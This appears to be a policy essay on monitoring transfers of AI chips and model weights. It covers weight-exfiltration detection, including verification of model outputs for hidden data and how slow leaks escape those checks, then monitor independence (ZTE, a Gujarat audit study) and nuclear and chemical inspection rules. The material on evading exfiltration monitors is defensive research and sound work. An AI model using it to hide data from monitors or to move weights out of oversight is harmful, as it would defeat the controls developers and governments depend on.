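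Some of those buildings belong to other companies. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic's models appear to run in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. (The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's set of safety rules.) Anthropic requires such hosts to have equivalent protections, including logging and approving access to models. A monitor would also need the hosts' cooperation, and the register would still not include undeclared copies.

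Storage and network logs can reveal a complete read of the weight files that matches no declared copy. The absence of such an entry is weaker evidence that no undeclared copy was made, because the logs may have gaps. Two incidents at Anthropic, neither involving stolen weights, show how gaps can arise. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's own report, describes a setting that for eleven months turned off both the biological safety filters on contractors' traffic and the record of what those filters would have flagged. In the other incident, AI agents outside the monitoring system deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computer cluster. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. A monitor could look for gaps by having the developer's staff make agreed test copies at random times and checking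 that each one appears in the logs.

Hardware can make a copied file useless. The developer encrypts the weights, and a separate service releases the key only to a chip that proves with a signed message that it is genuine and runs approved software. The chip decrypts the weights in a protected part of its memory. If the monitor held part of the key, the developer couldn't start an encrypted copy at a new site without the monitor's help. The signed message doesn't show where the chip is, so the monitor would also need a location check.

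Scher and Thiergart suggest using such chips to show that a tested model is the one in use, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. Encryption also can't protect against unencrypted copies made earlier, for instance during training. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, in February 2026 the company listed a study of protected computing at every stage of a model's development as one possible project, but it went ahead with two others.

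### Checking a model's answers for hidden data

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a way to look for weights hidden in a model's answers. A language model writes by calculating the probability of each possible next token and drawing one at random. The computer generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so an honest computer with the same model, question and seed should nearly always draw the same tokens. The check has three steps:

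- The company logs every question, answer and seed.
- A separate, isolated computer replays a random selection of them.
- It flags tokens that an honest server would have been very unlikely to choose, and security staff investigate serious discrepancies.

Computers sometimes get slightly different results from the same calculation, because their chips may add the numbers in a different order and round differently. A thief who wants to avoid being caught by the check can hide data only within these small differences. For a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues cut the hidden data that could escape to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At a site that sends out 1 terabyte a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one. If the thief could first compress the model to 144 gigabytes, the 200 days would fall to about 29.

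The false alarm rate is 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the introduction. If the rate applies to single tokens, an honest answer of 500 tokens would produce about five false flags at 1%, while at 0.01% about one such answer in 20 would contain a false flag.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested Rinberg and colleagues' earlier rule by raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. At least 98% of honest sequences of 250 answers set off a false alarm, and the rule missed the simpler of two attacks completely. The test was somewhat harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified how to combine flags over time.

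Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead combine evidence from many answers into a score. The score starts at 1, rises when a suspicious kind of disagreement becomes more common than it is in honest traffic, and triggers an alarm at 200. If honest traffic stays like the sample used to set up the test, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor watches. The monitor would therefore need to be told when the model or its software changes, so that it could set up the test again.

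The experiments used four models with 3 to 32 billion weights. When the thief didn't know the seeds, the alarm sounded in every simulated theft, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and never on honest traffic. A thief who knew the seeds was harder to catch. The test caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token on one model after a median of 85 answers, but on another model it missed a leak of 0.030 bits per token in every sequence of 250 answers.

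A leak that slow is almost useless for stealing a large model. At about 1.3 tokens per word, the thief with 200,000 text accounts would collect 5 megabytes a day and need about 80 years to get the whole compressed file. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, roughly 13 pages of text. Operators who encrypt their weights therefore have to keep the keys away from the software that answers users.

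Both designs, from papers co-written by Keri Warr of Anthropic, suit a developer that wants to catch someone stealing its weights. They assume that the logs and the replay computer are trustworthy and that data can leave only in the answers. A monitor that suspects the developer would have to run the logging and the replays itself. The developer could still send a copy over a link that carries no answers, so the monitor would also need its own recorders on every cable that leaves the building.

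### Security levels and company statements

Rinberg and colleagues summarise five levels of security for model weights that the research institute RAND set out in 2024. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop most opportunistic professionals. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable cyber institutions. At level 5, a developer could plausibly claim to stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations, but could not guarantee that nobody will take a copy.

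In May 2025, Anthropic reported "preliminary" limits on traffic out of the systems that hold its weights. It expected to eventually lower these limits enough that stealing a model unnoticed would be very difficult, even for someone who had already broken into much of its network. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires after a limited time. Anthropic said it had not designed these protections to stop sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically.

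This was still true in August 2026, according to rud.is. Anthropic's Risk Report listed traffic limits among ten controls on weights and said that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. The company removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version without saying which six, so a monitor would need the full version to learn whether the traffic limits have known weaknesses.

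In October 2026, Anthropic said in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had built a prototype that checks whether the answers from its live service come from a particular set of weights. This could show that a declared file is the one in use, which a hash can't do. But the original aim was to detect attackers who alter a model, so the prototype isn't evidence that Anthropic can detect a stolen copy. Anthropic also plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", although in May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By January 2027 it wants central records of all its critical AI development work, which would help a monitor allowed to read them.

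### What a monitor could certify

A monitor could certify that a declared copy arrived if an inspector watched the recipient calculate the hash. It could also certify that the known copies were accounted for on a given date, but only if it had access to every registered site, including those of cloud hosts, and to logs that the developer couldn't edit.

No monitor could verify that no other copy exists. A terabyte of weights fits on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp, and a stored card uses no power and sends no signals. Using the copy requires hardware, but a single server with eight H200s is enough, and the satellite methods that find large data centres cannot detect it. Scher and Thiergart note that watching every running copy of a model is also hard, because the monitor must first know where all of them are.

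Companies face the same difficulty when they make such claims about themselves. In April 2026, contractors used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key for Anthropic's models, which gave them access to one unreleased model for about two weeks. Anthropic reported that nobody took any weights, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* accepts this. The claim is plausible because a key for asking a model questions doesn't normally give access to its files, but the claim rests on the company's own investigation.

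For a limited time, a monitor could certify that nobody has sent a complete copy of the weights out of a quiet site over the network. It would need to have recorded all outgoing traffic since the weights first arrived. If the site has kept to the one-year cap of 0.25 megabits per second, the compressed file would take about 52 days to leave, even if all of that traffic were stolen data. The guarantee lasts that long, provided that nobody can compress the model much further. After that, the monitor would have to show that the traffic did not contain the weights. For a busy service that sends out 3 terabytes of answers a day, the guarantee would last just over an hour.

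For copies that leave by other routes, the monitor would depend largely on what people report. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of claims, and an employee who helped to make a secret copy may be the only witness. Such a witness could prove that an undeclared copy exists, but one could still exist even if many other employees knew of none.

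## How the appointing party affects a monitor's authority and independence

A monitor of model weights depends heavily on the company's records and on what its staff will reveal. Whoever appoints the monitor can use fees, access and the threat of dismissal to influence what it reports. The best-documented example in export control is ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that for more than three years had two American monitors at once. An experiment with pollution auditors in India gives stronger evidence on whether auditors become more honest when the companies they check no longer choose and pay them.

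### Six points of comparison

| | State-appointed monitor | Company-appointed monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute, licence, court order or settlement | A contract with the company |
| Who pays | The government, or the company on the government's orders | The company, or the monitor's own donors |
| Access | Set by the law or order; a refusal can bring penalties | Set by the contract; a refusal is at most a breach of contract |
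| Reporting line | The government, sometimes with the company's board | The company, and the public if the contract allows it |
| Power to stop a transfer | Seldom its own, but the government can refuse a licence or ban exports | None, unless the company agrees to wait for approval |
| Dismissal | By the government or a court | By the company, unless the contract prevents it |

Who can dismiss a monitor or cut off its funding is a better guide to its independence than who pays it. ZTE pays for the monitor that BIS chose but gains little influence over it, because withholding the fee may breach ZTE's settlement with the US government. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but it would lose its access if the company ended the arrangement.

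An evaluator working under a contract and a monitor working under a settlement may have the same formal access, but they have different options when a company refuses to hand something over. The evaluator can protest, publish the refusal if the contract allows, or leave. The monitor can report the refusal to an agency that can fine the company or cut off its supplies.

Monitors do not normally decide whether a transfer goes ahead, whoever appoints them. A government that appoints a monitor can stop a transfer, but it can also do so without one, as the Commerce Department did with its June 2026 letters to Anthropic.

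### ZTE's court monitor

In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to conspiring to illegally export American equipment to Iran, obstructing justice, and lying to federal agents. It paid about $892 million in fines and forfeiture. ZTE also admitted 380 violations of the export regulations, 96 of which were attempts to obstruct or evade the investigation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* describes how ZTE hid evidence from the lawyers and forensic accountants it had hired itself. In early 2016, ZTE set up a team to destroy or clean up records of its Iranian business. Each member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan, or about $150,000. The lawyers unknowingly passed false statements to the government. These investigators could mislead anyone who relied on them, even if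 they were honest.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* with ZTE required an outside monitor for three years. Under the original terms, ZTE would propose three candidates, and the department could accept or reject them. The monitor would have access to all relevant records, premises and employees. If ZTE claimed that information was legally privileged or a Chinese state secret, and the monitor could not settle the matter, the department would decide whether to press for access.

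If the monitor found credible evidence of an unreported illegal transaction, it would normally tell ZTE's general counsel first. ZTE then had 14 business days to inform the department before the monitor had to do so itself. The monitor could also go straight to the department. That discretion would matter a great deal in a case about AI chips, because a company could move a warehouse full of chips within 14 business days.

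The judge, Ed Kinkeade, changed these terms before he accepted the plea. He rejected the agreed monitor, chose a former Texas judge, James Stanton, and made him a "judicial adjunct", or officer of the court (Monahan, Snyder and colleagues, 2017). He also removed the Justice Department's role in reviewing the monitor's work plan. The department and ZTE accepted the changes because ZTE's temporary licence to buy American goods was about to expire, according to sources cited in *U.S. experts resign from monitoring China's ZTE Corp* (Freifeld, 2017).

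Neither ZTE nor the prosecutors had chosen Stanton, so on paper he was more independent than most corporate monitors. But he was a civil and personal injury lawyer with no experience of US trade controls, and he had dedicated a book to Kinkeade, whom he called his mentor. Freifeld found that the revised agreement no longer listed the qualifications a monitor needed.

Two consulting firms with the relevant expertise joined Stanton in June 2017 and left in late August after disagreements about his approach. One of Freifeld's sources said he had at first restricted their access to ZTE's documents and officials. Stanton, who had no ties to ZTE himself, then relied for advice on Ernst & Young, which earned fees from ZTE and had been its auditor since 2004. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official who had worked on the case, cautioned that early problems in a monitorship usually sort themselves out.

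### The false letters

In November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE wrote to the US government about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. It had not sent the letters of reprimand it described, and all but one of the employees concerned received their 2016 bonuses. ZTE admitted this in March 2018, and on 15 April BIS activated a suspended seven-year ban on ZTE taking part in transactions involving American exports.

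American officials have given different accounts of who caught ZTE's lie. In the 2022 *Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, Kinkeade credited the monitor's team. According to BIS, ZTE confessed in response to the agency's 2 February 2018 request for details of the employees' jobs, pay and bonuses.

Both accounts may be right. BIS received the monitor's first audit report in January 2018, so the report could have prompted the request a few weeks later. But the report is confidential, and each institution had a reason to credit its own side, so the case is weaker evidence for court monitors than Kinkeade's praise implies.

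On 13 May, President Trump announced on Twitter that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business quickly, because too many people in China were losing their jobs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) signed a new settlement in June and ended the export ban after ZTE had paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, according to a BIS order from July.

### The coordinator chosen by BIS

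The new settlement added a second monitor, called a special compliance coordinator, for ten years. Under the *Superseding Settlement Agreement* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), BIS selects the coordinator and ZTE pays. ZTE can give reasons for removing the coordinator, but only BIS can decide to, and its decision is final. ZTE may not hire the coordinator or any of the coordinator's staff until five years after the order ends. The original plea deal set a two-year hiring bar for the court's monitor.

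The coordinator must have full access to personnel, records, systems and premises relevant to export compliance. The coordinator was expected to need at least six assistants, also at ZTE's expense. If ZTE thinks a request is too burdensome and can't settle the matter with the coordinator, BIS decides. ZTE must also keep its export records in the United States or make them fully accessible from there.

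The coordinator reports equally to BIS and to ZTE's chief executive and board, at least every three months in the first year and every six months after that. A coordinator who finds credible evidence of an unreported illegal transaction must promptly tell both BIS and ZTE, whereas the original plea deal would have allowed ZTE a 14-day head start.

The coordinator can't stop a shipment, but BIS can penalise ZTE for any breach of the settlement, including a failure to cooperate or to pay the coordinator's staff. BIS can take the $400 million, revoke export licences and impose a ten-year ban. These penalties give ZTE a reason to comply with the coordinator's requests.

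In August 2018 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) named Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor, as coordinator for ZTE and promised him "unprecedented access" across the company. In October the court extended its own monitor's term by two years, to March 2022, and gave that monitor the same powers as Howard, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Court Extends ZTE Compliance Monitor's Term to 2022* (2018).

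### What the two monitors achieved

Kinkeade wrote in 2022 that ZTE's compliance programmes had been "effectively nonexistent" when he first sentenced the company. By then the parent company and all the subsidiaries it controlled had such programmes, though he questioned how well they worked. He summed up ZTE's record of compliance as "sometimes" and believed that the company would have made little progress without the monitor. He had chosen the monitor himself, however, and the case was largely sealed.

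The monitor also reported problems that were still unresolved when his term ended. He reported that ZTE had not set up compliance programmes at every subsidiary and affiliate or corrected improper exports of controlled goods, and that some of its compliance software was flawed or untested. The Justice Department told the court that it was not in a position to prove these violations and that they were suitable for the BIS coordinator to review.

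By that time the court had little left to threaten ZTE with. It had imposed the maximum fine, and the company had served five years of probation, possibly the legal limit. Kinkeade found that ZTE had taken part in a conspiracy to commit visa fraud, but he didn't revoke its probation, partly because it was unclear what further punishment he could impose. The monitor had lost practical authority without any change in its formal powers. ZTE's cooperation had declined around March 2021, a year before its probation ended.

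The company's compliance statement for 2025–2026 lists Howard as still in post. ZTE (2026) tells its staff to expect announced and unannounced visits, and claims significant progress in export compliance. BIS can activate the ban until June 2028, so Howard has had stronger backing than the court's monitor had towards the end. But his reports are not public, and ZTE's praise for its programme is poor evidence that he has changed the company's behaviour.

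His mandate is also limited to export control. The Standard's *China's ZTE may pay more than US$1 billion to the US* reported in December 2025 that ZTE might have to settle years-old allegations of foreign bribery. Bribery is outside Howard's mandate, so those allegations don't count against him. A monitor of AI transfers would need a mandate that covers both chips and weights, or a company could satisfy the monitor on one while hiding a transfer of the other.

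### Criminal settlements and foreign-investment reviews

ZTE's court monitor was unusual because a judge chose him. In most American criminal settlements that require a monitor, the company proposes candidates and prosecutors choose among them. A May 2025 memorandum by Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, keeps that approach for the division's cases and requires approval from senior officials. It tells prosecutors to weigh the expected benefit of a monitor against the cost to the company, cap the monitor's hourly rates and agree on a budget.

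These limits address a real complaint, because a monitor who bills by the hour has a reason to keep finding work. They also make the monitor's resources depend on current government policy. In 2025 the department ended some monitorships early, including the one at the commodity trader Glencore. A company that expects the government to lose interest has less reason to cooperate.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks, uses monitors in a similar way. It can approve a purchase on condition that the companies hire an outside monitor. The companies usually propose and pay the monitor, but the agencies can object to the choice, and the monitor reports to them. A 2018 law requires CFIUS to ensure that the monitor owes the companies no fiduciary duty, which is a legal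 obligation to put their interests first.

This arrangement could be useful when a foreign investor buys an American AI developer and may gain access to its weights. That access needs checking for as long as the buyer owns the company, and a monitor could keep checking who receives it long after the sale. However, in February 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to avoid open-ended agreements of this kind and prefer specific steps that companies can finish by a deadline.

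### The Gujarat experiment

ZTE is a single company, and both of its monitors were American appointees. To find out whether the method of appointment affects auditors' honesty, researchers need to vary the method across many similar audits and independently measure what the auditors report on. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a study of industrial pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

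Under the state's existing system, each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, which changed several things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
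- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- A second team repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for fine particles in smoke, but the back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

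Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the improvement at the dirtiest plants. They apparently did so because better reports made the threat of punishment more believable.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. Their answers changed depending on who had hired them and whether anyone might check, so it is hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest people.

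Most of the changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without central payment or back-checks. A government that adopted only the cheapest part could not expect the full effect.

### A field with few qualified evaluators

The Gujarat method is worth copying for chip counts because counting chips is similar enough to measuring smoke. Two teams that read the same serial numbers a week apart should get the same result, except for recorded repairs and moves. Many engineers could learn the work quickly, and there are enough data centres to assign teams at random.

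Checks on weights are harder to repeat. A second team can recalculate a file's hash, but it can't re-examine network traffic that nobody recorded. Judging whether a developer's logs are complete also takes rarer skills, and only a few dozen organisations evaluate frontier models.

Random assignment loses much of its value when few teams are eligible. If eight teams are qualified to inspect a developer's storage systems and a conflict-of-interest rule excludes five, the developer knows it will get one of the remaining three and can cultivate all of them. An inspector may also hope to work for the developer later, no matter who pays for the inspection. A long ban on such jobs, like the five-year one in ZTE's settlement, would help, but it could also drive scarce experts out of the field.

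Back-checks deter falsification less when there are few audits. If a second team re-examines 20% of reports, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one re-examined, compared with 36% for an auditor who falsifies two. Raising the second figure to 89% would require re-examining about two-thirds of all reports. With only a handful of frontier developers, it would be simpler for the second team to re-examine every report.

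Developers could pay a levy into a central fund that pays whichever team does the work, regardless of how many evaluators there are. But a company that can still choose its evaluator or withdraw the evaluator's access would keep much of its influence, as METR's unpaid work for Anthropic illustrates.

### Private auditors under public rules

A law can require a company to admit an auditor without making the auditor a government employee. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose such a system for leading AI developers. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies.

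Their proposal covers more of what a transfer monitor needs than the evaluator contracts of autumn 2026 do. It lists model theft among the risks to audit and the allocation of computing power among the information auditors should see, but it doesn't give auditors the power to approve transfers.

Brundage and colleagues also want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would provide the back-checks used in the Gujarat experiment but not the random assignment or central payment, because under the American model listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. Several contributors to the proposal work at organisations that already evaluate AI companies,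 including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work well, and their organisations would gain influence if audits became compulsory.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The developer would have chosen the auditor, published a redacted report and given the state attorney general the full version on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't itself oblige them to commission an audit.

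A company that is required to have an audit cannot end all outside scrutiny when an auditor's contract runs out, but it may still be able to replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. A public register of auditors narrows the company's choice only if the registrar can detect false reports and remove the auditors who write them. Requiring auditors to report a resignation or dismissal directly to the regulator would make replacement riskier for the company.

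State laws of this kind would have limited effect on transfers abroad, because California can't give an auditor the right to enter a customer's building in Malaysia.

### Independence from the company and from the state

ZTE's settlement requires the coordinator to be independent of ZTE and its affiliates, and specifies that he is not an employee or agent of BIS. But BIS chooses the coordinator, settles disputes and can dismiss him, and he performs his duties "in consultation with BIS". Nothing may limit what he shares with US agencies. These terms protect him well against pressure from ZTE but poorly against pressure from the US government.

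That arrangement is sensible for punishing a company that has broken American law. It would be less suitable for a transfer disputed between the United States and another government, because the other government could dismiss an accusation from BIS's coordinator as easily as one from BIS's own agents. It would be more likely to believe the coordinator if he reported that every chip was in place, because it would assume BIS wanted a different finding.

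The government's wishes can also change. In April 2018, BIS had good reason to want evidence against ZTE. A month later, the president wanted the company back in business. A state-appointed monitor may therefore be pressed to find violations during a dispute and to overlook them during trade talks. A company that wants to keep its customers and licences will nearly always prefer a report that finds no violations, so the likely bias of a monitor it appoints is easier to predict.

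METR's position at Anthropic is roughly the reverse of Howard's. The US government did not choose METR and can't order Anthropic to replace it, but METR depends on Anthropic for access. The court monitor at ZTE was independent of the company and, after Kinkeade's changes, largely independent of prosecutors and BIS. But he was still an officer of an American court, so this independence would have done little to reassure a Chinese official.

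The company's government can also limit a monitor. ZTE agreed that BIS could check the use of American goods in China outside the usual understanding between the US Commerce Department and China's commerce ministry, but ZTE could not waive the Chinese government's control over its own territory. The settlement also lets ZTE withhold information from BIS as a Chinese state secret if it describes the documents and asks Beijing to release them. Beijing therefore kept a say over some of the evidence, though it had no part in appointing the coordinator.

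The coordinator fails the tests of neutrality on appointment, payment and dismissal, because BIS or ZTE controls each of them alone. He does better on the fourth test, reporting, because both receive his findings. Sharing reports this way takes little effort, and BIS could do the same after an ordinary end-use check abroad.

### Evidence that would settle the question

No published study compares state-appointed and company-appointed monitors of AI transfers. The Gujarat experiment makes it likely that monitors report more truthfully when the company neither chooses nor pays them and someone else repeats their work. It doesn't show that governments choose better monitors than companies do, because the monitors were assigned at random and the regulator had no diplomatic interest in the results.

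The ZTE case could provide further evidence. From October 2018 to March 2022, two monitors with equal powers oversaw the company, one for a court and the other for BIS. If the US government released their reports, with trade secrets removed, researchers could see whether both monitors found the improper exports that the court's monitor reported, and how soon each found them. Because this would compare two American institutions, it would reveal little about company-appointed monitors. It could still show whether the court and BIS, the agency responsible for export policy, received different accounts.

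For chips, governments and companies could adapt the proposed field trial of location tracking to test the monitors themselves. Testers would secretly remove or swap some servers, with the owners' consent. The organisers would then randomly assign each site a monitor chosen by a government or one chosen and paid by the operator, and the testers would count missed discrepancies and false accusations.

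A test comparing two kinds of monitor needs more sites when the difference between them is smaller. If one kind reported 90% of the discrepancies and the other 60%, about 32 sites in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 90% and 80%, the test would need about 199 sites in each group. There are enough data centres for either test, but too few frontier developers for a similar test with model weights.

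Such a test would also measure commercial pressure better than political pressure. A monitor hired by an operator would know that an unfavorable report might lose it the next contract, whereas a government would have little at stake in a planted discrepancy. Researchers would need to compare the original reports from real disputes, such as the one over Megaspeed, with a later independent count to learn how state-appointed monitors behave when the truth is inconvenient for their government.

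## The notification, verification and inspection rights a neutral monitor would need

Even a monitor that two governments have chosen carefully can do little without legal rights to information and access. Inspectors of nuclear material and dangerous chemicals already have such rights over international transfers, with exact notice periods and limits on what they may see. A monitor of AI transfers could borrow many of these terms, but it would need new ones for remote access and model weights, which have no equivalent in nuclear or chemical trade.

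### Nuclear transfers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their uranium and plutonium in peaceful use. Its standard agreement with them, INFCIRC/153, sets thresholds in "effective kilograms". One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment (the fraction that is uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need). So 400 kg of uranium enriched to 5% also counts as one effective kilogram.

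A state must notify the IAEA before it exports more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material, normally at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping. Smaller shipments to the same country within three months count together, so an exporter can't avoid giving notice by splitting an order. The notice gives the quantity and composition, the destination, the packing site, the expected dates, and the point at which the recipient state takes responsibility. The importing state files its own notice, with the delivery address and the planned date of unpacking. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission passes these duties on to companies.

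With this information, inspectors can measure and seal the material before it leaves and check it again on arrival, but they may not delay the shipment or the unpacking. At each stage, one state is responsible for the material and must send a special report without delay if any may have been lost in transit.

INFCIRC/153 provides for three kinds of inspection:

- Ad hoc inspections cover a state's first declaration and its transfers. For transfers, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice.
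- Routine inspections compare records with the material at agreed points in a plant. The IAEA gives 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium and a week for others, and it can make some visits unannounced.
- Special inspections take place when the state's information is inadequate. The state has to agree to any extra access, and a dispute can go to the IAEA's Board or to arbitration.

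A state has 30 days to accept or reject each inspector the IAEA proposes, and can reverse that decision later. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the Board considers what to do. State officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them.

These rules concentrate on declared material. After Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while its agreement was in force, the IAEA concluded that it also had to look for undeclared activities. In 1997 its Board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extension that 136 states had in force by January 2021, according to an IAEA fact sheet. Under the protocol, states report exports of specially designed nuclear equipment, and inspectors can visit the places that make or import it, as the IAEA's *Strengthening measures* explains. The IAEA can ask for access to an undeclared location with 24 hours' notice and to some declared facilities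 with two hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

Accelerators are more like this equipment than like uranium, because the buyer keeps and uses them for years. But the equipment reports can arrive months after the export. NNSA's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a US government guide, gives the deadline as 60 days after the end of each quarter, so the IAEA might not learn of a 2 January export until 30 May.

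### Chemical transfers and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter about the chemicals in its Schedule 1, such as nerve agents, which have few peaceful uses. Under the treaty text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, a member may send these chemicals only to another member, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The recipient may not pass them on to a third state.

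Both states must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer, however small. The one exception is a transfer of up to 5 milligrams of the toxin saxitoxin for medical use, which they can report as late as the time of transfer. Each state also declares the quantity, recipient and purpose of every transfer within 90 days after the end of the year. American companies must tell BIS 45 days ahead and may also need an export licence, according to a copy of the US rule on CustomsMobile.

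Notice from both the sender and the recipient lets a monitor check a transfer with little effort. If Singapore announces a shipment of 10 grams and Malaysia expects five, the OPCW knows what to ask before any inspector travels. States must also report planned changes to facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals 180 days in advance, according to the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

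Any member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state can vote. This protects inspections against a veto much better than MIRI's draft AI treaty does.

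However, the team may have to wait up to five days from the notice to get inside. The inspected state can dispute the boundaries of the site and has up to 108 hours after the team lands to let it in. Within 12 hours of the landing, the state must begin recording which vehicles leave. Once inspectors reach the site, they can examine outgoing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars. The inspection can last up to 84 hours.

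Inside the site, the inspectors and the state negotiate what the convention calls managed access. The state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It can also ask the inspectors to pick some of the buildings at random instead of entering them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of the cover.

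No inspector may come from the accusing or the accused state. The accusing state can propose an observer, and if the accused state refuses, the final report mentions the refusal. The report also assesses how well the accused state cooperated, and every member receives a copy.

### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear accounting works because material can't be in two places at once. If ten kilograms leave one plant, ten should arrive at another, and the IAEA investigates any difference. The method suits chips even better, because inspectors can count them exactly, whereas measurements of bulk nuclear material always have a margin of error. It doesn't work for weights, because sending them makes a copy and the sender keeps the original.

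A company in Shenzhen can remotely use accelerators in Malaysia, which it couldn't do with uranium, and the user can change from one hour to the next. A monitor notified only of shipments would miss these transfers of computing power. It would also lack environmental sampling, one of the IAEA's best ways of finding secret work, because copying model weights leaves no traces in soil or air.

A challenge inspection can take five days, which matters more for a data centre than for a chemical plant, because a plant is hard to dismantle. In that time, an operator could drive a thousand chips away, or an employee could leave with the weights on a memory card. Searching everyone for a memory card would be intrusive and probably futile.

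Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have banned chemical weapons, and most states have renounced nuclear ones, so inspectors can look for violations. No treaty forbids a country from owning accelerators or a frontier model, so unless governments also agreed on limits, an AI monitor could check only whether declarations were true. The leading AI powers might also refuse to open some sites. The United States kept a national security exclusion in its Additional Protocol, described in the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), and would probably insist on one for AI.

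### Advance notice

A monitor couldn't handle a notice for each of the world's more than 20 million frontier AI chips. The US threshold for remote access, 12 million TPP or about 758 H200s, would be a practical starting point for requiring notice because companies already have to calculate it. The IAEA's three-month rule, which adds successive shipments together, should also apply. Otherwise a distributor could send the same buyer 700 H200s in January and another 700 in February without notifying the monitor.

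Two weeks before packing should be enough time to compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records and to arrange for someone to seal the crates. The seller and the recipient should each file a notice containing:

- the type and number of chips, their serial numbers and their total TPP;
- the seller, the buyer, their ultimate parent companies and the expected users;
- the packing site, carrier, route and expected dates;
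- the building where the chips will run, and who is responsible for them at each stage.

A developer could register each building two weeks before model weights first arrive there, giving details of the owner, the security and the control of the encryption keys. It would then report each stored copy within 24 hours, giving the file's hash and size, the sender, the recipient, the time and the purpose. A two-week wait for every copy would be unworkable, because a developer may have to move its service within hours if a data centre fails. A developer that planned to publish its weights should give two weeks' notice, because publication can't be reversed.

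### Later changes

Chips can change hands or be moved long after delivery, so the duty to notify has to continue. An operator should give notice before it resells chips, moves them to another site or lets a customer rent more than the threshold. A takeover should require notice when the parties sign the deal, before the new owner takes control.

Repairs and disposals are less urgent and could go into a monthly list. INFCIRC/153 similarly gives states 30 days after the end of a month to report changes in their stocks of nuclear material. The list would need serial numbers, because a smuggler could otherwise write off working chips as broken and sell them.

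### Records that the declaring company doesn't control

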